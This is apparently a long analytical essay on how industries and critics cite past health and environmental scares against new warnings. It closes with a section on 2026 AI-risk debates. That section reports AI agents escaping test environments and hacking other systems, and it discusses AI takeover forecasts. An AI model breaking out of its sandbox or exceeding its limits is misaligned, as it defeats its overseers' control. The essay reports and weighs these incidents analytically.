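In experiments, admitting an error appears to help a great deal. Eiser and White asked 64 people how eight events at a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. In one, the managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of what turned out to be a faulty warning system. This openly admitted false alarm raised trust more than an openly reported real emergency did. When the managers kept a false alarm from residents, trust did not fall. It fell heavily only when they missed a real danger and concealed it. When they missed one and admitted it, trust fell much less. Overall, whether the managers had judged the danger correctly made no significant difference to trust.

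The same arithmetic as before shows why this can be rational. Suppose that careful critics publicly correct 80 per cent of their errors and careless ones only 20 per cent. A false alarm multiplies the odds that a critic is careful by one third, but a public correction multiplies them by 4, so the two together raise the odds. If a newcomer starts with a 50 per cent chance of being careful, that chance rises to 57 per cent if they raise a false alarm and publicly correct it, and falls to 8 per cent if they stay silent after the error becomes known.

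Campaign groups may gain less credibility from a false alarm than plant managers do, for two reasons. A manager who shuts down a reactor loses money by being cautious, which shows that safety came first. A campaign group that raises an alarm may gain publicity and donations, so the alarm isn't evidence of good faith. The experiment also presented each event only once, and Eiser and White expect that people would not tolerate several false alarms in a row.

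A correction is also weaker evidence of honesty when the truth would have come out anyway. *The Independent* praised Greenpeace's apology in an editorial, *Better to blunder than to lie* (1995), but pointed out that the inventory Shell had commissioned was bound to reveal the mistake. Schoon reported that Shell had not ruled out dumping the buoy at sea if it could win over the public, so the apology carried some risk for the campaign. But a correction on 19 June, the day before Shell backed down, would have been riskier and therefore better evidence of good character.

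Groups and researchers that did not retract have often kept their influence too. NRDC stood by its Alar estimate, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences still supported NRDC's broader point about children. Séralini's team republished its retracted rat study, and the Kenyan ban it had helped prompt lasted long after the retraction. The cases differ in too many ways to show what a retraction would have changed, but they give little support to the idea that critics who refuse to correct themselves soon lose their audience.

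Greenpeace's international office drew up guidelines that would make false claims a sackable offence. Greenpeace Germany set up a research department and began requiring measurements from two independent laboratories before publishing a result. In the Brent Spar case, that rule would have helped only if the second laboratory had taken its own samples, because the original samples did contain oil.

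## How industries use past scares against later warnings

An industry can cite one group's false alarm against a different group years later. In February 1999 the Environmental Working Group, a US campaign organisation, warned that more than 320,000 young children a day ate an unsafe dose of methyl parathion, an insecticide sprayed on apples and peaches. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organisation, called it unconscionable to publish such a report "ten years after the debunked Alar scare", according to another campaign group, Pesticide Action Network (1999).

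The Alar case had little bearing on the warning about methyl parathion. A different group, NRDC, had published the Alar estimate, whose main weakness was its figure for how readily a chemical causes cancer in mice. Methyl parathion is a nerve poison, and the Environmental Working Group had compared children's intake of it with the government's own safety limit. That August, the manufacturers agreed with the EPA to end the use of methyl parathion on all fruit and many vegetables because of the risk to children.

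The Farm Bureau relied on only one past scare, but other opponents of regulation have compiled long lists. A compiler chooses past alarms, labels them false and publishes them together. Anyone who wants to discredit a new warning can then add it to the list. The choosing and labelling matter most, because readers rarely learn which alarms the compiler left out or why the listed ones count as false.

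### A catalogue of "unfounded" scares

The best-known list of past scares is the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). The 2004 edition covers 27 alarms, from weedkiller on cranberries in 1959 to industrial chemicals in farmed salmon in 2003. Its compilers hoped it would make readers question the next scare in the headlines.

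The compilers chose alarms that had attracted wide publicity and reached "closure in terms of public and regulatory response". That rule cannot separate false alarms from true ones, because the public also loses interest and regulators also finish their work after a warning that proves right. The compilers also applied the rule unevenly, leaving out breast implants because the dispute was unfinished but including mobile phones, for which Hansen and Tickner later found too little evidence about long-term use to reach a verdict.

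The list's compilers admit that some of the risks they label "unfounded" were real but very small, and that in other cases people had failed to weigh a risk against a product's benefits. The list includes nitrites, although only the proposed ban was a mistake, and Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted. Other entries were unfounded, including the claim that vaccines cause autism.

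The compilers also misread the precautionary principle and then attack their misreading. The United Nations wording they quote applies to serious or irreversible damage and supports only cost-effective measures, but they restate it as a rule that nobody may sell a product unless it is certainly harmless.

The council defended Alar and accepted donations from Uniroyal, Alar's manufacturer, according to the magazine Mother Jones. Leaked accounts show that corporations and large private foundations supplied 58 per cent of its donations in the second half of 2012, including $30,000 from Bayer CropScience and $22,500 from Syngenta, both pesticide makers. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the food industry, cites 2009 emails in which the council asked Syngenta for $100,000 to write a paper and a book about its weedkiller atrazine. The council later released a book defending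 atrazine. Its executive director, Gilbert Ross, told Mother Jones that the sources of its support were "irrelevant to our scientific investigations".

Industry money does not make any entry false, and the council campaigned against smoking for decades. But donors can influence which alarms a group investigates, so even if all 27 entries were correct, that would not show whether the council had passed over alarms that proved true.

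### Tobacco smoke among the scares

In January 1993 the EPA published its finding that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, wanted to discredit the finding. Lawsuits later forced the industry to release many of its internal papers, which are unusually good evidence of intent because the company's own consultants wrote them.

Tom Humber of the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller advised Philip Morris to look for news stories about "EPA excesses and mistakes unrelated to tobacco". He also named apple growers among the possible allies. Rampton and Stauber's *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"* quotes the reason from a company strategy document: "The credibility of EPA is defeatable, but not on the basis of ETS alone." ETS stands for environmental tobacco smoke, the industry's usual term for second-hand smoke.

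The opening page of *Bad Science* (1993), a draft handbook in the tobacco archives, lists asbestos, pesticides, dioxin, radon, tobacco smoke and water quality as subjects on which scientists had criticised government studies. Asbestos, radon and tobacco smoke all cause lung cancer. The better complaints about asbestos and radon concerned the cost of particular rules, such as those for removing asbestos from buildings or radon from drinking water. By listing them with tobacco smoke, the handbook used an argument about overcautious remedies as an argument against the finding that smoke is hazardous.

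Philip Morris then paid another public relations firm, APCO Associates, to set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. APCO's *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993) lists among the group's aims encouraging the public to question the validity of scientific studies and helping Philip Morris "with its issues nationally and in target states". The plan was to give reporters fact sheets with examples of unsound science, and to give members new examples every month. APCO chose to launch the coalition away from Washington and New York because it expected journalists elsewhere to ask fewer questions.

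The coalition described itself to the press as a "grassroots-based" watchdog, but Philip Morris budgeted $880,000 for it in 1994. Rampton and Stauber, who write critically about the public relations industry, found that nearly every news release mentioned Alar, while many did not mention tobacco. One advertisement quoted C. Everett Koop, the former US surgeon general, on the safety of Alar, then discussed asbestos, dioxin and finally second-hand smoke. A casual reader might have concluded that Koop doubted the danger of second-hand smoke, when he was one of its best-known critics.

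APCO also listed people who might sign ghostwritten articles about tobacco smoke. According to SourceWatch's *Dioxin, DDT and "other scares"*, one candidate had already proposed a book that grouped tobacco smoke with Alar, dioxin, DDT and asbestos. The blog Scepticwatch (2013) reproduces what appears to be a Philip Morris memo that describes smoke, Alar, dioxin and mobile phones as objects of "unfounded fear".

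The handbook did contain one objection to the smoke finding itself, that the EPA had lowered its statistical standards. The agency had used a 90 per cent confidence interval instead of the usual 95 per cent. Scientists could debate that choice using the data, without reference to the apple scare. Later reviews with more data, including the surgeon general's in 2006, confirmed that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer.

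The coalition's effect on public opinion is harder to determine. Rampton and Stauber cite a survey by Edward Herman, a media scholar, of 258 newspaper articles from 1996 to 1998 that used the term "junk science". In 62 per cent, the term referred to arguments by environmentalists, other critics of corporations or injury lawyers, and in only 8 per cent to science that companies had manipulated. The coalition had promoted this use, but so had other business groups and several authors, and nobody has separated their effects.

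### Judging a publicist by past campaigns

*The Fear Profiteers*, a 2000 pamphlet by Bonner Cohen, John Carlisle and colleagues, organised its list of campaigns around Fenton Communications, the firm that had publicised the Alar report. Besides Alar, the list included warnings about silicone breast implants, a growth hormone given to dairy cows, and phthalates, which make plastic toys and medical tubing flexible.

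Several of the editors had taken part in the earlier efforts. Humber had proposed in 1993 to build up Cohen's reputation as an expert on the EPA. Steven Milloy had become director of the tobacco-backed coalition in 1997, and Elizabeth Whelan had founded the American Council on Science and Health.

The approach Cohen and colleagues took is still fairer than listing unrelated chemicals, because a publicist's record is relevant to whether the next campaign deserves belief. But the record has to include the successes. Cohen and colleagues found no Fenton campaign that was right, and wrote that the claims had "all been refuted in public". They had some grounds for saying this about breast implants, since large studies had not found the diseases that many plaintiffs blamed on silicone. Their judgment on phthalates was premature, because in 2008 Congress banned three of them from children's toys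 and restricted three more until scientists had reviewed them.

The pamphlet also quotes David Fenton as saying that the Alar campaign was designed to raise money for NRDC, and concludes that public health "was not the issue". That does not follow, because a group can want donations and also believe its warning, just as the council can take money from pesticide makers and believe that pesticides are safe.

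### Alar as shorthand

Opponents of regulation began citing Alar soon after the scare. In October 1990, Bidinotto (1990) argued in *Reader's Digest* against "Big Green", a California ballot measure to phase out pesticides that caused cancer in animal tests. NRDC had helped to draft the measure. Bidinotto told readers not to "cave in to the next campaign". Voters rejected the measure the following month, but it also covered forests and offshore oil, so Alar was at most one reason for its defeat.

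By the mid-1990s many journalists treated Alar as a standard example of hysteria. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1997) collected examples, including a *New York Times* reference to "a scare that turned out to be overblown". The journalist Elliot Negin searched a database for articles from January 1995 onwards that contained both "Alar" and "scare". About 80 took a position on the danger, and all but a handful presented the affair as a fuss over nothing. The American Council on Science and Health reports this result with approval in *An Unhappy Anniversary* (1999). The search probably exaggerates how one-sided the coverage was, because a writer who took the danger seriously would be less likely to use the word "scare".

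The council's case rests partly on the claim that Alar residues never caused disease or death, which nobody could have known. Roughly 400,000 in every million Americans develop cancer at some point, so doctors could not have noticed the 45 extra cases per million that the EPA had estimated. The council's argument is stronger when it cites scientists who compared the risk with that of other foods. One official at the National Cancer Institute said the risk was lower than that from a peanut butter sandwich.

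Environmental groups have disputed this account. In August 1998 a *New York Times* column put Alar at the top of a list of unwarranted scares, and within two weeks the National Environmental Trust, a coalition of campaign groups, paid $23,800 for an advertisement in reply. In 2013 a columnist cited Alar in attacking opponents of fracking. Mitchell Bernard, NRDC's litigation director, replied in a Washington Examiner letter, *NRDC was right on Alar in 1989 and it still is* (2013), and called the usual story an "Alar-as-martyr" fable.

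Bernard was right that expert bodies still regarded Alar's breakdown product as a carcinogen. But he called the 1989 report accurate without mentioning that its estimate depended on a potency ten times higher than the one in newer studies. Each side presents only the facts about Alar that support its case, and neither account is a good guide to the safety of fracking.

A column from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, cites the council's catalogue and argues that the Alar affair showed the regulatory process to be "hardly trustworthy". On that view, the affair is a reason to distrust every later EPA decision, whatever the chemical and whoever raised the alarm.

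### Food-disparagement laws

The Alar scare also changed the law. Apple growers lost their case against CBS because they could not prove any statement in the broadcast false. Farm and food trade groups then pressed for laws that would make such cases easier to win, and thirteen states passed them during the 1990s. These laws let producers sue people who falsely claim that a perishable food is unsafe. Several define a statement as false if it is not based on reliable scientific evidence, so a critic could lose over a warning, even a reasonable one, that was merely unproven.

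The most famous test of a disparagement law came in Texas. In April 1996 the television host Oprah Winfrey discussed mad cow disease with a guest who warned that it could spread in the United States, and she said this had put her off burgers. Cattle prices fell and ranchers sued. The judge threw out the claim under the disparagement law, and in 1998 a jury rejected the rest of the case. An appeals court upheld the result in 2000 because the ranchers had not shown that anyone had knowingly made a false statement.

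In 2012 ABC News ran reports on a processed beef product that its critics called "pink slime". The manufacturer, Beef Products Inc., sued in South Dakota for $1.2 billion, and the state's disparagement law allowed it to seek three times its losses. ABC settled during the trial in 2017, and its parent company, Disney, disclosed a cost of $177 million. The settlement did not establish that the reports were false. Small campaign groups could not survive a bill of that size, or even the legal fees for a case they eventually won. Disparagement laws may therefore deter warnings without producing many judgments, though it is hard to count the warnings that people decided not to give.

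### The ice age that scientists supposedly predicted

People who doubt global warming often say that scientists in the 1970s predicted a new ice age. If true, this would be relevant because the same field would have made the earlier mistake.

Peterson, Connolley and Fleck tested the claim in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008). They searched scientific journals for papers on future climate published from 1965 to 1979 and sorted them by their projections.

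| Projection | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 |
| Neither | 20 |
| Warming | 44 |

Of the 51 papers that predicted warming or cooling, seven (14 per cent) predicted cooling. Those seven received only about 12 per cent of the citations, so other scientists did not treat them as especially important. Other researchers might classify a few papers differently, but they would have to reclassify a great many to find a consensus on cooling.

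The story has some basis in fact. The northern hemisphere had cooled slightly since the 1940s, and in 1971 two scientists calculated that a large increase in airborne particles could trigger an ice age. One of them, Stephen Schneider, soon concluded that they had underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. *Newsweek* and other magazines published alarming articles about the cooling.

Some quotations have also lost important qualifications. The columnist George Will cited a 1976 paper in *Science* as a forecast of "extensive Northern Hemisphere glaciation". The paper described a trend over several thousand years and excluded any human influence on the climate. Compilers of scare lists usually dispute alarms that somebody did raise, but in this case they attributed an alarm about global cooling to climate scientists as a whole, most of whom had not raised it.

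### When past alarms are good evidence

Past false alarms can be relevant to a new warning, but how relevant depends on the reference class, the set of earlier cases someone compares the warning with. Three collections of cases give very different impressions of how often warnings are false.

| Collection | How the compilers chose cases | Warnings they count as false |
|---|---|---|
| American Council on Science and Health | Alarms they considered unfounded | 100% |
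| European Environment Agency's first volume | Early warnings on which nobody acted in time | 0% |
| Mazur | Health warnings that became public controversies | 42% |

The first two figures result entirely from how the compilers chose the cases. Suppose critics have raised 1,000 warnings. A compiler could find 27 false ones to publish whether 900 were false or only 100. The list would look the same either way, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common false alarms are. Estimating the rate requires a collection that counts both true and false warnings, as Mazur's does.

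Critics of industry are also selective when they cite only tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, where the warnings were right. Hansen and Tickner write that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their review cannot support that comparison because it covered only alleged false alarms.

Many critics accuse companies of following the tobacco industry's "playbook" whenever they dispute a study. Philip Morris did attack sound research, but the maker of a safe product would dispute a mistaken study too. Uniroyal had a financial reason to say the mice in the Alar tests had received too high a dose, and the United Nations reviewers largely agreed. A company's denial is therefore weak evidence either way. Secretly paying for a group that poses as independent is stronger evidence of bad faith, because a company with a good case has less need to hide its role.

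A fairer reference class includes every past warning that matches the new one on features people can observe before they know whether it is true, such as the type of evidence and the record of the person giving the warning. The EPA's finding on second-hand smoke relied on studies of people, mostly the non-smoking wives of smokers, so saccharin and Alar, where the evidence came from rodents, were poor comparisons.

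Saccharin is a good comparison for a warning that depends on a single high-dose experiment in rats, and a manufacturer is entitled to cite it. But vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, is also a good comparison. In the early 1970s researchers found that it caused cancer in rats, including a rare liver cancer. In 1974 doctors reported the same liver cancer in workers at a PVC factory in Kentucky.

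## What these cases warn AI safety advocates about

In the autumn of 2026, people debating artificial intelligence also began to argue about which past alarms it resembles. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in November Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, told an audience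 in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

Sceptics answered warnings about AI with lists of earlier panics. Opponents of regulation cite nuclear power, and some AI campaigners study the protests against GM crops to learn how to win.

### The sceptics' comparisons

The political scientist John Mueller compares warnings about AI with failed predictions of war. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller 2026) cites a British prime minister's warning that another world war would wipe out European civilisation, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. Mueller chose predictions that failed, so his list, like the American Council on Science and Health's catalogue, cannot show how often such predictions fail. Some of the warnings may also have helped to prevent what they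 predicted. Mueller approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but people seldom decide to until someone has warned of the danger.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. The paper counters that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure counts only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was roughly right about the size of a disaster that began within a year. The paper's other examples, forecasts of famine and overpopulation, are better.

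The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* says that elites have panicked about every new technology from the printing press to television. Television's harmlessness is weak evidence about AI, because few people thought television could kill everyone, whereas AI's own developers say that AI might.

In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) objects mainly to the remedy. He argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of AI because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, defence and commerce. Such laws might be enough for a faulty medical chatbot but not for a system that nobody can switch off. Assessing his argument requires knowing whether a court could act before the harm occurred, and past panics provide no evidence about that.

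Other sceptics distrust the people giving the warnings. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by AI insiders have been wrong and that working in the industry makes insiders less reliable. In a second essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says that the industry itself imposed the story of extinction on the public. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of such talk made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more after each warning.

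In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), published a day earlier, Marcus accused the companies of doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent. Someone can therefore doubt the extinction warnings and still want strong action.

The suspicion about motives reflects a real difference from the earlier cases. Shell did not warn that the Brent Spar could cause a catastrophe, and Uniroyal maintained that Alar was safe, whereas some of the gravest warnings about AI come from people who build it. Such a warning is usually good evidence, since it might drive customers away or lead governments to intervene. It is weaker evidence if it also advertises how powerful the product is. Coxon gave up his job, so he is unlikely to have been promoting Anthropic, though his forecast could be sincere and still be wrong.

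A company's exaggerations may also harm outside campaigners. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, complains that company staff give round numbers without evidence and leave the public unsure what to believe. Jones thinks this distracts from serious risks such as AI attacks on infrastructure. He also says that the industry's earlier warnings, including those about losing control, have not come true, but that claim is no longer quite accurate.

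### Nuclear power as a warning against regulation

An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, uses the nuclear precedent to argue that the United States must not regulate AI heavily on the basis of speculative fears. According to the website Live in the Future, nuclear power suffered from many small rules that each seemed reasonable, and AI will suffer in the same way.

That account leaves out slow growth in electricity demand, which was probably the main reason US utilities stopped ordering reactors. transhumanist_atom_understander observes that technology enthusiasts mostly hear about overregulation and seldom about weak demand or cheap gas. Demand for AI is growing quickly, so similarly strict rules might do less to stop it.

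The nuclear record better supports a narrower complaint about timing, because delays and new rules cost far more once construction was under way. The AI equivalent would be a new requirement imposed after a company has spent months training a model. Advocates could prevent much of that cost by asking for rules that specify in advance which tests a model must pass.

Other people cite nuclear power as a good example. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants companies to release their most advanced models only after slow planning and with several layers of protection. Comparisons with nuclear weapons are even more common. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts that both technologies give a few individuals enormous responsibility, but points out that AI companies release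 their models to the public, so much of the harm depends on what users do. A reactor also stays in one place, so it is much easier to inspect than a model that someone has copied.

AI data centres' need for electricity has also become a reason to relax the rules for nuclear reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, object that a supposed AI arms race will distort how radiation risks are weighed against benefits. Advocates who think AI is dangerous have another reason to object, since they would see faster AI development as a harmful effect of cheaper power.

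### Modified crops as a model for campaigns

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) examines whether protests have ever held back a powerful technology. It estimates that protesters raised the probability of Europe's moratorium on GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 points. It concludes that campaigners can defeat commercial interests, and that visible disasters such as Fukushima help them do so.

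Harrison discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He spent only two to four hours on most of the cases, though he studied the GM protests in more depth. He looked for technologies that protesters might have influenced, so his examples show that protests can work but not how often they do.

His estimates measure the protesters' influence, not whether they were right, which looks doubtful in both of these successes. The health claim against GM food has not held up, and closing German reactors caused an estimated 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. If protests raised the chance of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, they account for an expected 110 to 330 of those deaths each year. An AI campaign that copied those methods could be just as successful in pushing for the wrong policy.

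Harrison also advises campaigners to emphasise injustice, because arguments about future risk do not mobilise people. This may help draw people to protests, but those who join because they resent a company have less reason to leave when the evidence changes. Greenpeace said its opposition to GM crops was permanent.

Other campaigners look to the Nuclear Freeze, the movement of the late 1970s and 1980s to stop the superpowers from adding to their nuclear arsenals. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, mocks the choice and quotes a columnist who saw no strategic sense in the idea. Harrison estimates that the movement added 20 to 40 percentage points to the chance that President Ronald Reagan would turn towards arms control, and 5 to 15 points to the chance of the later treaties. A freeze between two governments is a closer model for an international AI agreement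 than a consumer boycott is, but those governments could count each other's missiles, and inspectors would find computer programs much harder to count.

### A ledger of AI warnings

The track record of people who warn about AI is a better guide to their reliability than past warnings about apples or reactors.

| Warning | Who gave it | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The language model GPT-2 could help people spread fake text (2019) | OpenAI, its developer | Premature |
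| Chatbots will help novices to make dangerous viruses | AI companies, governments and outside researchers | No significant effect with models from mid-2025, unsettled for newer ones |
| AI will become good at hacking | AI companies and outside researchers | Borne out |
| AI systems will get out of their developers' control | Outside writers since at least 2014, later company staff | Borne out in part |
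| AI could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Amodei, at Anthropic | Open until September 2027 |
| High risk of a takeover within three years | Christiano, on a board at OpenAI but speaking for himself | Open until November 2029 |
| More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Hubinger, at Anthropic | Open until 2036 |

The table covers prominent warnings, so it cannot show what share of all AI warnings are false. It also gives no reason to think either companies or outsiders are generally more reliable.

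OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. Many outside researchers thought the company was exaggerating. It released larger versions in stages, published the full model that November, and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Much better models later made fake text cheap to produce, so the warning was early but not baseless. The precaution also did little harm, because it delayed a research model by nine months and OpenAI could end the delay whenever it chose.

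The biology warning has had a much stronger test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best chatbots of mid-2025. They spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

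So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. This is good evidence against a tenfold increase, but not against a doubling. The chatbot users also got further through most of the procedures.

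The models have also improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, while newer models were more accurate. Better advice may still not be enough for someone with poor manual skills and no teacher. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but they did all the tasks on a computer.

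Chatbots could also help trained scientists do dangerous work, and a trial of novices cannot measure that separate risk. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Anyone who said in 2025 that chatbots had already made it easy for amateurs to build viruses overstated the evidence, but it is still unclear whether the broader warning is right.

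The warnings about hacking have held up best. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so the result does not show how they would fare against an alert security team.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, have also attacked real systems. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) mentions one such case involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026), Amodei cited recent cyberattacks by AI models when he called for slower development.

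These incidents support the people who said that capable systems would not always stay within the limits set for them. They are much weaker evidence for predictions of a takeover, because the companies found out and could still switch the agents off. An advocate who presents a breach of a test environment as the start of a takeover repeats the mistake campaigners made with the monarch butterfly study, which showed a real hazard but not how large it was.

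### From a hazard to a number

Tests of AI models mostly identify hazards. A model that answers difficult virology questions has a dangerous ability, but the score does not show how many people will die. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes a review of how far such tests are from an estimate of actual risk. To get from one to the other, an advocate needs at least three more numbers:

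people who try each year × chance that each succeeds × deaths from a success = expected deaths a year

A critic who writes out a risk calculation lets readers see which numbers matter and replace those they doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 people a year try to cause a pandemic, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a success would kill 10 million people. That makes 10,000 expected deaths a year. If AI raised the chance of success by the same proportion as in the laboratory trial, the total would be 14,000 at the central estimate and about 26,000 at the upper end of the range. If only one person a year tried, every total would be a tenth as large. A laboratory exercise may also be a poor guide to an attack.

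Publishing the assumptions matters just as much for extinction forecasts. Someone might arrive at 10 per cent by assuming an 80 per cent chance that developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a decade. The same person might put the chance that it pursues goals its makers did not intend at 50 per cent, the chance that people then fail to stop it at 50 per cent, and the chance that everyone dies as a result at 50 per cent:

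0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

Marcus doubts several of these steps, especially the last, because people are resilient and live all over the world. If he gave the last step a probability of 1 per cent and accepted the other estimates, the overall probability would be 0.2 per cent. The two sides would then know that they disagreed mainly about whether losing control means extinction. Christiano already treats the number of deaths as a separate question from takeover, which he defines as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals, make the important decisions and cannot be stopped.

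AI campaigners have already been careless with a statistic. In 2023 the campaigner Tristan Harris promoted the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* points out that the survey behind it contacted 4,271 experts but only about 150 answered that question, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 75 people. A later survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues found that 38 to 51 per cent gave at least that probability, depending on the question's wording. The claim was not far off, but by overselling a weak source Harris gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss it, much as NRDC did with its potency figure for Alar.

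### Forecasts that can fail

Mueller complains that if humanity survives the next decade, people who predicted a 10 per cent chance of extinction will claim to have been 90 per cent right. He is correct that survival could hardly refute such a forecast. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster who says 10 per cent and a sceptic who says 1 per cent are equally likely to be right. Ten safe years would lower the listener's confidence in the forecaster only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

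Christiano has taken a greater risk with his reputation. He called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. If three such years passed without a takeover, the same listener's confidence that he, rather than the 1 per cent sceptic, was right would fall from 50 to 34 per cent. That is a significant drop, but it would not settle which of them was right.

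The forecast's condition about speed could lead to a dispute later. If governments slow development a little and nothing happens, Christiano's supporters may say the slowdown worked, while his critics say he was wrong. He could prevent much of that dispute by stating now how much slowing would make the forecast no longer apply.

Shorter-term forecasts about smaller events are more useful for building a track record. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano also sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows. People will be around to check that forecast whether or not it comes true, but they can check it only if he says which abilities would count. Amodei's warning about the internet also has a date, but it needs a similar test because "could take over" might describe an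 ability nobody ever uses.

An advocacy group could publish its forecasts in one place with dates and probabilities, and mark the failures as clearly as the successes. If events happen about as often as it predicted, the group can cite that record when people quote only its worst mistake. It should also correct errors before an opponent finds them. OpenAI's report that it had seen little misuse of GPT-2 is a modest example, and outside groups could do the same when a feared harm doesn't occur.

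### Choosing what to ask for

Critics can forecast well and still propose a bad remedy. Germany closed reactors while coal plants kept running. Advocates who want to stop an AI project should likewise ask what would happen instead. Other developers might catch up, perhaps with weaker safety rules. Companies might also keep using older models longer, as democracies did with old reactors, and customers would lose any benefits of the new model.

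Christiano's own proposal takes one such effect into account. He wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months. Otherwise an adversary could steal a company's methods or models and race ahead just when the company wanted to slow down. He made this proposal in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), which reports that he had China in mind. Rivals could still use the pause to catch up through their own research, so its value depends partly on how far behind they are.

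When the evidence is weak, measures that governments can undo are safer, but governments can be slow to undo them. Kenya's supposedly temporary GM ban outlasted the retraction of the study behind it by almost nine years. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* raises a similar concern about AI and argues that governments which act to prevent a catastrophe find it hard to admit failure. The institute campaigned against Covid restrictions, so it is not a neutral source, but the Kenyan case supports the concern.

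It would help if a pause expired after a year unless the legislature renewed it, because supporters would then have to produce new evidence to keep it. Under a permanent ban, that burden falls on opponents. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and the case for the ban needs to be considerably stronger than the case for the pause.

Reversibility can also be a reason for restriction. A company that holds back a model today can still release it next year, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or stolen. This is a better argument for delaying the release of a powerful model than for closing a service that the company can switch off at any time.

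Advocates should also consider who will copy a rule. European shoppers lost little by avoiding GM food, but Zambia refused GM maize when its people were hungry. A strict limit on medical chatbots might similarly do little harm in a city full of doctors but much more in a district with none. Lind's point about separate uses applies here. A law that covers only the few most powerful models would do less damage when copied than one that covers "AI" in general. Advocates could also name the cheap, ordinary uses they want to leave alone.

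### If the harm cannot be undone

Advocates have a strong answer to all these false alarms. Even a long series of mistaken precautions could be justified, because society can recover from needless worry, as it did over apples, but not from extinction.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a one-year pause costs $1 trillion. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and at the $7.9 million per life used in the German nuclear study, that is a loss of about $63,000 trillion, not counting future generations. The pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 63,000. If pauses always worked, but only one alarm in 100 was true, the 99 needless pauses would cost $99 trillion, about 0.2% of the loss avoided.

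An opponent could turn the same arithmetic against advocates by claiming a 1 in 63,000 chance that the pause itself leads to extinction, for example by giving the lead to a reckless developer. Nobody could measure that probability or the one advocates use. With stakes this high, the money hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the pause makes people safer.

| Effect of a pause on a 10% chance of extinction | Expected result |
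|---|---|
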